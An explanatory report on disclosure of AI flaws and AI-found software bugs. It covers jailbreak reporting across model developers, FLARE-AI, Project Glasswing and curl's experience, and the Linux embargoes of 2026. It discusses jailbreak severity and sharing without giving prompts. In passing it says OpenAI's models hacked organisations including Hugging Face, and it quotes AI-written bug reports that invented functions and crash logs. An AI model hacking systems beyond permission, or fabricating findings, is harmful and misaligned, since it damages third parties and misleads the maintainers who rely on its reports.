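Even if all four developers receive the report, they may disagree about its urgency. OpenAI's test for GPT-5.5 required a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Anthropic uses its own secret questions and grades the answers for detail and accuracy with an internal rubric. A jailbreak that gets very detailed answers to four of OpenAI's five questions might count as a partial success at OpenAI and a serious finding at Anthropic.

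The developers have some reason to keep the questions secret, because a public list would help people prepare for the test and might point attackers to useful topics. They could still publish the standard, such as how many questions a jailbreak must get a model to answer and how complete the answers must be. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is a step towards a shared standard for security work, but it doesn't cover biology.

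Finders with good contacts at developers still face this problem. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others. In its experience, developers listen but dispute severity, set their own schedules for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. An independent finder with the same jailbreak would probably get a weaker response.

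### One form for several developers

FLARE-AI is meant to spare the finder from writing a separate report for each company. Longpre and colleagues based its design on their comparison of 12 reporting systems and consultations with AI developers, security researchers, coordination centres and bounty platforms.

The systems ask for very different amounts of information:

| Form | Required fields | Total fields |
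|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | 5 | 9–20 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

A finder who sent one report to each of the first five would have to fill in at least 55 fields, many for the same facts. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more. The finder might also struggle to work out what happens next. Of the 12 systems, 8 coordinate with other organisations and only 3 accept anonymous reports.

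Recipients want report forms to have more fields because a complete report is quicker to triage, but senders want fewer, and some will give up on a long form.

A rough calculation shows why the second problem can matter more. Suppose every field is required and 2% of the remaining reporters give up at each one. About 87% would finish a 7-field form, but only 34% would finish one with 53 fields. Suppose also that the short form omits details that take six days of emails to get, that the long form needs no follow-up, and that when a reporter gives up, the developer learns of the flaw some other way after 60 days. The average delay is then about 13 days with the short form and 39 days with the long one. The long form would be faster only if fewer than about 1 in 440 reporters gave up at each field.

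Longpre and colleagues did not report how many people abandon each form, so the 2% is a guess. Real forms also make many fields optional. But the calculation suggests that a developer should usually accept an incomplete report and ask for details later.

A longer form does not always collect more kinds of information. The MITRE form has 53 fields and covers 19 of the kinds compared, while FLARE-AI has at most 30 fields and covers 22. Longpre and colleagues both designed FLARE-AI and chose the categories, which naturally favours their form. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or soon will, although recipients said they needed this to decide what to handle first.

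### How FLARE-AI works

A finder with the four-developer jailbreak would go through eight steps on the website. The first consists of three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions determine which questions appear later. Our finder would answer no to the first and yes to the second, and would then see questions about what an attacker would need. Answering yes to the last question ends the ordinary report and brings up advice on which authorities to contact, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

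In the second step, the finder names the affected systems and can give contact details. Some academics who tried the design did not know whether to select every affected model or just say that the problem was widespread. This matters for a shared jailbreak because the selection determines which developers the tool suggests as recipients.

The middle steps cover the type of harm, its severity, a description and the evidence. The form has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society, added after researchers pointed out that misinformation may do minor harm to one person but serious harm across millions. It also links to the selected developers' policies that the behaviour may violate. Someone who doesn't know a technical detail can choose "unknown".

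In the last step, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The tool preselects developers, coordinators and incident databases that seem relevant. It produces a structured file that other software can read and sort. Longpre and colleagues designed the tool to convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and others use, so recipients do not have to retype them.

When FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, this delivery was "not fully active", and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, according to Zhu and colleagues. Longpre and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that helped with the design, and say that several of the collaborating organisations had committed to connecting to the system. Neither step shows that a developer was already receiving reports through it.

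Carnegie Mellon University names one connection, to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to manage vulnerability cases. CERT/CC staff review the report and arrange disclosure if they think it is warranted. They can then warn all the affected companies, but none of them hears of the report until this extra review is finished. A finder who already has good contacts at the developers should also send them the report directly.

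Longpre and colleagues have tested the reporting form more than how reports are delivered. Security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer wording, the "unknown" option and descriptions for uploaded files. This is decent evidence that experts can complete the form, but it doesn't show that the form leads more people to report flaws or developers to fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. They also describe automatic status updates and different levels of access for different recipients, but report no tests of either.

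The tool's access levels need to work before it sends out any serious jailbreak. Its suggested recipients include incident databases that publish their entries. The tool is designed to send those databases only public information and to send developers the full technical details. If that separation failed, a finder trying to warn four companies could accidentally publish the method.

Making reports easier to send also increases their number. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such systems have to handle a large volume of reports, many of them not serious. Security researchers consulted about FLARE-AI expected many near-copies with slightly different prompts, and suggested grouping them by meaning. If a finder sends one false report to 12 organisations and each spends an hour on it, they use 12 hours of staff time, most of which a single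 shared check could have saved.

### What developers share with each other

Our finder might not need to contact four companies if the first one passed the jailbreak on. In March 2025, some developers signed a voluntary agreement to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

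The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. The Forum also built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. These protections should make companies more willing to share. A developer that shares details of a jailbreak shows its competitors where its model is weak, and it needs some assurance that they won't use this in a sales pitch.

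Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements in their safety and security. The report is the best available evidence that competing developers warn each other. Longpre and colleagues found little sign of such sharing, which is consistent with the Forum's account because its exchange is confidential.

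The Forum gives no figures for how many jailbreaks its members have shared, how many they held back, or how long after discovery the others received them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agreement gives developers prompt warnings or only a collection of old jailbreaks. Such a collection is useful for training classifiers even if it arrives months late, but our finder's jailbreak would need to reach the other developers within days.

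The Forum describes information sharing as a continuing exchange that anticipates future risks, and it reserves real-time work for incident response. It publishes no deadline for warning other members, and the agreement is voluntary.

Some secrecy is reasonable here too. The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to legal claims or triggers a duty to report to regulators. But the Forum could still publish the number of jailbreaks shared each quarter and the median delay without naming a company or describing a method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for public information on how much members use the channel.

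Even fast sharing within the Forum would miss some of the affected companies. SpaceXAI and the makers of many open-weight models are not among the six participants, so in our example SpaceXAI would still depend on its safety mailbox. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. In May 2026 it was still exploring how to share with governments, so it had no established way to take Amazon's finding to the US government the following month, even though Amazon and Anthropic are both members.

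### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a separate organisation that would take in jailbreak reports all year, grade them against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would set a limited embargo and help developers share fixes. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay them a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had proposed a similar body before the Fable 5 affair, a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standard reports to everyone affected.

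The following figures are invented to show how a clearinghouse might shorten the exposure window. Each of the four developers needs five days to fix the jailbreak once the right team has the report. If nobody warns a developer, it learns of the jailbreak some other way after 60 days.

| What happens to the report | First fix | Last fix |
|---|---|---|
| The finder tells one developer and stays silent | Day 5 | Day 65 |
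| The finder tells all four, but one ignores the email | Day 5 | Day 65 |
| A clearinghouse checks for four days, then tells all four | Day 9 | Day 9 |
| A clearinghouse tells all four at once and grades it later | Day 5 | Day 5 |

In the third row, the clearinghouse delays three developers by four days compared with direct emails, but brings the fourth developer's fix forward by 56 days. That is a good exchange if the fourth model is as capable as the others, but a bad one if it is too weak to give useful instructions, because the dangerous models stay open to the jailbreak for longer.

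The table also assumes that developers who ignore a researcher will answer a clearinghouse. That is plausible if they help fund the clearinghouse, but a company that has refused to join might ignore it too.

Telling everyone at once passes on false reports as well as true ones, although it looks best in the table. If four in five reports are false, forwarding every report to four developers causes 16 wasted checks for each true report. A clearinghouse that checked reports first and caught every false one would waste four.

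The clearinghouse could warn developers before it finishes verifying a report, because running a jailbreak takes much less time than grading it. It could try the prompt on all four models within hours and warn each developer whose model answered the request. Specialists could then spend several days judging whether the biological instructions would work. The quick test would also show which developers to tell, which a finder with one subscription may not know. The clearinghouse would need accounts that the developers do not suspend for misuse. Anthropic already gives its bounty participants free model access for authorised testing.

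Parts of such an organisation exist. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, accepts reports about any company's model and tests models against jailbreaks that have worked before. It says it already had 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 when the June report made headlines. That number doesn't measure how dangerous they were, and 0DIN has an interest in promoting its catalogue. But the practice is useful, because 0DIN can try a jailbreak reported against one model on a competitor's new release without waiting for somebody to rediscover it.

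Other groups have proposed channels that would overlap with a jailbreak clearinghouse. On August 4, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SAFE would analyse confidential reports of security incidents and misbehaving AI agents, then notify the parties affected. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. According to Channel Dive, the Linux Foundation promised that no single vendor would control the exchange, but it was unclear how widely companies would adopt it. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology keep a central database of AI flaws. This would help users compare products, but someone would still have to send urgent warnings.

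If there were several such clearinghouses, the finder could have to choose between them instead of between developers. Each clearinghouse would need to share reports with the others as soon as they arrived, or a jailbreak reported to one could be held there without the others learning of it.

A central clearinghouse would also be a tempting target because it would hold everybody's reports. If it received ten real jailbreaks a week and each took 30 days to fix, it would have about 43 unfixed ones at any time, and a single break-in could expose them all. It would add little risk to any one report. If each organisation that holds a jailbreak has a 1% chance of leaking it, going from four holders to five raises the chance of a leak from 3.9% to 4.9%.

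FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally. A clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and follows up with developers would have to store at least some of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared datasets for training classifiers, and these could contain thousands of working attacks. The clearinghouse could keep those datasets on a separate system and delete full prompts from its case files once every affected developer has a fix. Even organisations with security experience can be breached. Hugging Face, which helped draft SAFE, was among the organisations that OpenAI's models hacked.

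The clearinghouse would have difficulty staying independent if developers pay for the bounties and help write the grading standard, because they would have some influence over how serious their own flaws appear. But it needs their cooperation for test access and technical advice, and they might easily dismiss a standard written without them. Letting finders appeal grades to an outside expert would limit the problem, as would publishing how often each developer disputes grades.

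The proposed statistics would include the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time each developer took to fix them. A developer that attracts more testers would look worse on the number of jailbreaks even if its model were safer. Time to fix would be a fairer comparison, provided it is measured from when the clearinghouse first sends the report, even if the developer doesn't reply.

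## Bug reports written by AI: Project Glasswing and curl

AI systems now find flaws in ordinary software, such as web servers and encryption libraries, faster than people can check them. Few of these flaws are in AI systems themselves, but they are useful here because Anthropic and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have both published how many AI-written reports were correct and how many led to a fix. AI developers publish almost nothing comparable about jailbreaks.

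The two cases also differ in who verifies the reports. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic has outside firms check some of its models' findings before maintainers see them. At curl, a small team of maintainers has checked nearly every report itself.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to get important software fixed before attackers had models as good at hacking as its own. About 50 partners searched their own code with Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

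Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how a finding in open-source software reaches a maintainer. The model describes a suspected vulnerability and estimates its severity. One of six security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, then reproduces the flaw and reassesses the severity. If the flaw is real, the checkers look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainer, who decides how to repair it and whether to publish an advisory.

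Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without an outside check. In May, it said it did this when maintainers asked. Anthropic (2026) now describes such requests as only one reason for doing so, and warns that these reports may include false positives.

The table compares counts from two dates. A message on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) preserves the May counts of reports, projects and patches from Anthropic's public dashboard.

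| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Confirmed share of findings checked | 90.8% | 94.2% |

The 90.8% figure comes from Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, which describes all 1,596 reports as verified and says that the six firms triaged them first. But by Anthropic's count, 71% of the reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check. In November the share was still 63%.

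The confirmed share is the fraction of reviewed findings that the checkers judged real. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the candidates, and confirmed 6,009. The share doesn't cover the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly. It also may not hold for the remaining candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious.

It also includes some findings that do little for security. A bug counts as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic uses the firms' verdicts because the maintainers' verdicts come later, and it calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. None of these figures measures how often attackers exploit the flaws.

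The model was less reliable about severity. By May, checkers had assessed 1,752 findings that it had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) deserved a high or critical rating. A company that used the model's ratings to plan emergency patching would have wrongly treated more than a third of these findings as emergencies.

### Where the findings wait

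When the sender pays for checking, maintainers receive fewer bad reports, but the findings have to wait for the checkers. Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step. Confirmed findings can also wait to be reported. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates that needed no report, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because of limited capacity.

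In the spring, some maintainers told Anthropic that they needed more time to design patches and asked it to send reports more slowly. The software is equally exposed whether Anthropic or the maintainer is holding the report, but maintainers can't prioritize a flaw that hasn't been reported to them. Anthropic could send each project a short private list of its confirmed findings, with the severity and affected component of each, and let the maintainer request the reports on the most severe ones.

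Tuskira, a security vendor that promotes its own method for deciding what to patch, calls the gap between reports and repairs a "vulnerability deficit". It puts the ratio at about 16.5 to one, or 1,596 reports to 97 patches. But a snapshot taken nine weeks into a programme exaggerates the problem. If maintainers received 25 reports a day and fixed every one after exactly 60 days, they would be keeping up, yet the ratio on day 63 would be 21 to one.

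By November the ratio had fallen to about eight to one, but the number of reports without a known patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The usual delay between report and patch can't explain all of these. Every report in the May count was at least 164 days old by November 2, and even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, 61% of them would still have had no known patch. Some of them were presumably false positives or bugs that maintainers chose not to fix, and Anthropic misses some fixes that projects release without an advisory, but such cases would have to be very common to explain the whole gap.

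Tuskira found that maintainers took a median of about five hours to acknowledge a report in the spring, and by November maintainers had responded to 71% of reports. Most of the delay therefore came after someone had seen the report. Anthropic said in May that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average includes only bugs already patched.

The low patch count also made some people doubt the findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic now partly addresses this objection on its dashboard. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the finding's details. Once it publishes the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprint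 and confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten them. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the finding is real.

### How curl's problem changed

curl's maintainers had the opposite arrangement, in which the sender could pay almost nothing and the recipient did the checking. Their program has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices. In September 2025 the security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development. Someone on the team usually replied within an hour, but it could take several people several days to work out whether a report was right.

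Many AI-written reports at that time were false, and maintainers called them "slop". In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg gives an example of a report that named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugging session for a crash that never happened. Such a report could look coherent to a triage analyst, so somebody had to try it to find out that it was false. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) describes how these reports exhausted the team.

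curl had paid for vulnerability reports since April 2019, and it stopped on February 1, 2026. In the announcement, which LWN's *Stenberg* quotes, Stenberg complained about the time and mental strain of debunking slop, and about reporters who tried to present anything they found as a critical vulnerability. curl also left the HackerOne platform for GitHub. It went back in March because GitHub wasn't good enough for the purpose, but curl's disclosure policy still rules out rewards.

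The slop almost disappeared after curl ended its bounty, although that may not have been the main reason. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as crediting better AI tools, since many other projects saw the same improvement, including some that don't use HackerOne. People probably had less reason to send speculative reports without payments, but curl ended the bounty at about the time the tools improved, so the two effects can't be separated using curl's record alone.

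By April, 15% to 16% of the reports curl received described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). More of the other reports also described real bugs. But curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and the number kept rising.

| Period | Vulnerability reports to curl |
|---|---|
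| September 2025 | 3–4 a week |
| May 14, 2026 | 18 in 24 hours |
| Late May 2026 | More than one a day on average |
| July 2026 | None accepted |
| Week before October 24, 2026 | About 10 a day |

The May 14 count comes from Stenberg's weekly letter of May 18, 2026, where he says it equals two months' worth of reports two years earlier. *The pressure* (2026) gives the average for late May, and Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24, 2026 gives the latest figure.

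Better reports can mean more work per report as well as more reports. A maintainer can reject a report about an invented function after a quick search, but has to understand a detailed and mostly accurate one before deciding whether it matters. In October, Stenberg said that assessing a report takes hours to days. If the average were four hours, ten reports a day would take up the full eight-hour workdays of five people.

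### A month without reports

The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, 2026 (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). A flaw found on the first day had to wait 33 days before the project would look at it.

Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that the maintainers came back rested and had caught up on other work. Nobody needed an emergency CVE number during the break. Stenberg thought attackers were unlikely to have gained an advantage but acknowledged that it was too early to know. The break was a small risk for curl, which as of late May had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. A similar break would be much riskier for a developer whose model might give out instructions for a biological weapon.

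The pause did not reduce the number of flaws, and the reports kept coming afterwards. From October 26, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of recent submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity. Anyone can now comment on a report or improve a proposed fix. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that each report carries a public "assess" label until the maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is.

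Attackers can read these reports too, and Stenberg accepts that the policy gives them slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. curl is sharing reports before checking them when h, the daily harm in the earlier calculation, is small, so an attacker reading one does little harm. Each report still needs the same amount of work, so the policy saves the maintainers time only if enough outsiders do some of it.

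### Forty-five reports at once

In late October, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a standalone Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On November 5, the service sent curl a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers reached a first verdict on all 45 within two weeks (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

| curl's verdict | Findings |
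|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real problem, which is close to the share that the outside firms confirm in Project Glasswing. The similarity may be partly chance, since 45 is a small sample from one unusually well-tested program. Only 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, which had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Either percentage could accurately describe how many findings were right, depending on whether the question was about bugs or vulnerabilities.

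A first scan with Mythos in the spring had a similar result. It produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the maintainers upheld one, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report. Three of the others were limitations already described in curl's documentation.

Outside triage probably wouldn't have saved curl much of this work. A firm that checked only whether each bug was real would have forwarded about 41 of the 45 findings. Many AI-written reports to curl describe odd combinations of options that hardly anyone would use, and the maintainers are best placed to recognize those combinations. Senders can pay to reproduce a bug, remove duplicates and draft a fix, but the recipient still has to judge whether the bug endangers users.

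Senders who don't pay for any of this have little reason to hold back weak findings. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing each finding for half an hour would cost $128,000 in total, about 400 times as much as the scan.

### Backlogs inside companies

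Companies that scan their own software have similar trouble. ProjectDiscovery, which sells vulnerability scanning tools, surveyed security staff and found that nearly half of teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close findings or lower their priority without fully checking them. Three-quarters of teams said their backlog had grown over the past year. Most large companies had more than 1,000 untriaged findings, and about a quarter had more than 10,000.

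Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* suggests that many unchecked findings are probably real. Among teams that skip full checks, 57% said that at least three-quarters of the findings they do check are genuine. But a sensible team checks the most plausible findings first, so the unchecked ones are likely to include a higher share of false positives. The survey also depends on what people chose to admit. More than half of security leaders said their teams closed unchecked findings, compared with about a third of the practitioners who do the triage.

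Half of respondents said hiring more people would not solve the problem. Teams with five or more sources of findings, such as scanners and bug bounties, were nearly twice as likely as teams with one or two to close findings without a full check. This result favors a company that could sell a replacement for several of those tools, but it is plausible because different tools describe the same flaw in different ways.

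HackerOne has an interest in the subject too, since it runs bounty programmes and sells help with triage. Kara Sprague of HackerOne argues in *AI floods security teams with findings* (2026) that the advantage now lies in what teams do with the findings. Faster repairs don't always shrink the backlog. If 20 flaws arrive each week, a team that goes from fixing 10 to fixing 15 will still fall behind by five.

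### OpenAI's plan for critical flaws

OpenAI also checks findings before it sends them. In June, its *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme in which security engineers review AI findings and help with repairs. According to SecurityWeek, they confirm the flaws, remove duplicates and develop patches before maintainers receive anything. More than 30 projects joined, including curl. The programme could not prevent the flood of reports to curl in October, because it can only check the reports it sends.

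In October OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws in very widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and develop a fix. They use AI models to look for related flaws and ways around the fix.
2. Selected organisations get an early start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, while a security vendor writes rules to block attacks.
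3. The people running the response bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the fix comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Maintainers decide who learns about a vulnerability first. They are supposed to consider whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret, and to treat comparable organisations alike. Each organisation gets only the details it needs for its work. These rules make it harder for an AI company to favour its own customers and partners. But they also give maintainers more work, and maintainers may not know which hosting companies can keep a secret and may find it hard to refuse a large one.

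The plan came out of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to OpenAI's October announcement, *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) dates the first discovery of a way to exploit the flaws to August 11 and PHP's release of fixes to October 21. OpenAI attributed the 71-day delay to the major changes that PHP's engine needed.

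The early notice leaked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a consultant posted about the flaws online after a contact, who had heard it from someone else, said there was no embargo. Other people also leaked the news, and the PHP Foundation brought the release forward by one day. The foundation also said the software distributor Chainguard had broken the embargo by more than six hours. Chainguard's co-founder defended the decision and said the company had released its fix to everyone, not only customers.

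The leak did limited damage because the fixes were almost ready. It would have been far more dangerous in August. In the consultant's case, people had passed on the warning without its condition, so the first line of such a notice should give the embargo date and forbid forwarding. OpenAI's plan provides for a change of schedule after a leak, but it covers only critical flaws, so it would not have helped curl with its 45 minor findings.

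### Which remedies save time

Projects have tried or proposed several ways to deal with the volume of reports. One is to require proof of reproduction, such as a small program that triggers the flaw. In 2025 this would have stopped many of the invented reports. It excludes much less now, because a reporter can get an AI system to write the proof with "just a prompt or two" (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). OSS Scanner attached proofs to its 45 findings, and a perfect test for real bugs would have removed only four of them.

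Proofs still save time overall, since the maintainer doesn't have to work out how to trigger the bug. To address today's reports, maintainers would have to require something else, such as an example of an existing application that the flaw would affect. That would exclude many reports about odd combinations of options. It could also exclude a serious flaw that affects only private software the finder has never seen, so maintainers should treat a missing example as a reason to wait, not to reject the report.

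Giving priority to reporters with good track records, like the fast lane in the earlier calculation, changes the order of the queue but doesn't shorten it. Track records are also becoming less informative. All of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the months before October 22 involved AI, so a newcomer with a good tool may send better reports than an experienced researcher with a poor one.

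A limit on open reports would give senders a stronger reason to choose carefully which findings to report. curl already allows each contributor only two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. Under the same limit, the 45 OSS Scanner findings would have arrived in 23 batches. If the maintainers cleared a batch every two days, the last would arrive after more than six weeks. This would protect the maintainers, but it would shorten the process only if the sender used the wait to discard weak findings. Findings that look critical would need an exemption.

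AI triage is most promising for duplicates. Maintainers sometimes receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row, because different people run similar tools on the same code. Software that groups these reports removes work instead of passing it to someone else. Just over a third of respondents in ProjectDiscovery's survey said AI helped them triage faster. Those teams were also less likely to feel bad about their backlog, but teams that were already doing well may have adopted the tools first.

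AI is poorly suited to deciding what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg finds that it still gets this wrong, although human reporters do too. A second model may make the same mistake as the one that wrote the report, so its agreement would add little evidence. A wrong rejection would be worse than a slow answer, because the finder might give up and leave the maintainers unaware of a real flaw.

Many people would also like a patch with every report. At curl this saves little time, because the maintainers can usually fix a problem quickly once they understand it. It would help more in the projects that asked Anthropic to slow down because they lacked time to design fixes.

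Maintainers still have to check the patch. Some of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often the curl team had to work out the fix itself. Eleven of the reported bugs were still open on November 18. One finding recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. May (2026) gives an older example in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. In September 2006, a small change to the encryption software in Debian, a version of Linux, looked harmless but made the keys it generated easy to guess.

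Maintainers and companies can save the most time by running the tools on their own code, because nobody has to send them a report. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool to them. By the end of those three weeks, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them. The two sets of vulnerabilities may not be equally hard to fix, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap to companies fixing their own code. curl's maintainers also run AI analysis tools on their own code, which helped them fix 200 to 300 bugs in eight to ten months.

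Even then, the companies that use the software have to install the new version. Tuskira estimates that they commonly test a patch for an ordinary software package for two to six weeks before installing it, and longer for encryption software or embedded devices.

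## How long a report can be kept private: the Linux embargoes of spring 2026

Companies that take weeks to test a patch are safer if attackers learn of the flaw late. In spring 2026, two Linux flaws showed how hard it can be to keep attackers from finding out early. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has public source code, and its developers discuss most changes on public mailing lists. Most users get the kernel through distributions such as Ubuntu, Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, so a fix has to pass from the kernel's maintainers to the distributions before those users can install it.

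People who find a flaw in the Linux kernel can privately warn its maintainers and the Linux distributions. The kernel's security team helps maintainers write the fix, and a separate private mailing list, linux-distros, lets distributions prepare their updates before the flaw becomes public.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Both flaws let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. Copy Fail had been in the kernel since 2017. A researcher at the security firm Theori picked out a promising part of the code, and the firm's AI tool then found the flaw in about an hour of scanning, according to the tool's own site, Xint Code. Theori told the kernel's maintainers, and after they released a fix, it published the flaw on April 29 with a working exploit.

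Nobody had warned the Linux distributions about Copy Fail through their private list. Openwall (2026), which publishes records of that list, has no entry for the flaw. Several major distributions had no official update when the exploit appeared. On May 1, CISA listed the flaw as exploited, according to SecPod's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail* (2026).

Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, did arrange an embargo. Dirty Frag combines two flaws in the Linux kernel's networking code, one in ESP and the other in RxRPC.

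| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 29–30 | Kim reports both flaws privately to the kernel's maintainers and posts patches on a public list |
| May 5 | The ESP fix enters the public networking code |
| May 7, 15:01 UTC | Kim tells the distributions, with an embargo of five days |
| May 7 | A researcher known as SiCk publishes an exploit for the ESP flaw |
| May 7, 18:59 UTC | Kim publishes both flaws and a full exploit |
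| May 8 | The ESP flaw has a fix in the kernel, but the RxRPC flaw does not |
| May 14 | CERT/CC notifies vendors |
| May 20 | CERT/CC publishes its note |

The embargo lasted three hours and 58 minutes. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Administrators could disable the affected parts of the kernel, but iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* explains that this also stopped AFS, a distributed file system, and IPsec, which many companies use to encrypt network traffic.

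Kim had agreed with the distributions to publish everything if a third party released an exploit during the embargo. According to Reconix, the reasoning was that defenders are better off with one authoritative account. That is persuasive for the ESP flaw, since attackers already had an exploit for it. But SiCk's exploit didn't cover the RxRPC flaw, which was still unpatched the next day according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). Kim could have published the instructions for disabling all three kernel modules first and held back the full exploit for a few days. This might not have gained much time, because Kim's RxRPC patch had been public since April 29.

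CERT/CC's official warning, *Local privilege escalation in Linux Kernel (Dirty Frag)* (2026), did not appear until 13 days after the disclosure and seems to have been partly wrong. It describes an error in reassembling network packets that might allow remote attacks, while other accounts describe a flaw that only someone who already has access to the machine can use. An administrator who relied on the warning could have focused on the wrong machines.

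### How the embargo broke

Kim wrote only that an unrelated third party had published the exploit. If a member of the private list had leaked it, the list would need fewer members or stricter rules. If someone had found the flaw independently, a shorter embargo would be the best remedy. If someone had worked it out from the public patch, the maintainers would need to keep the patch private or warn distributions before posting it.

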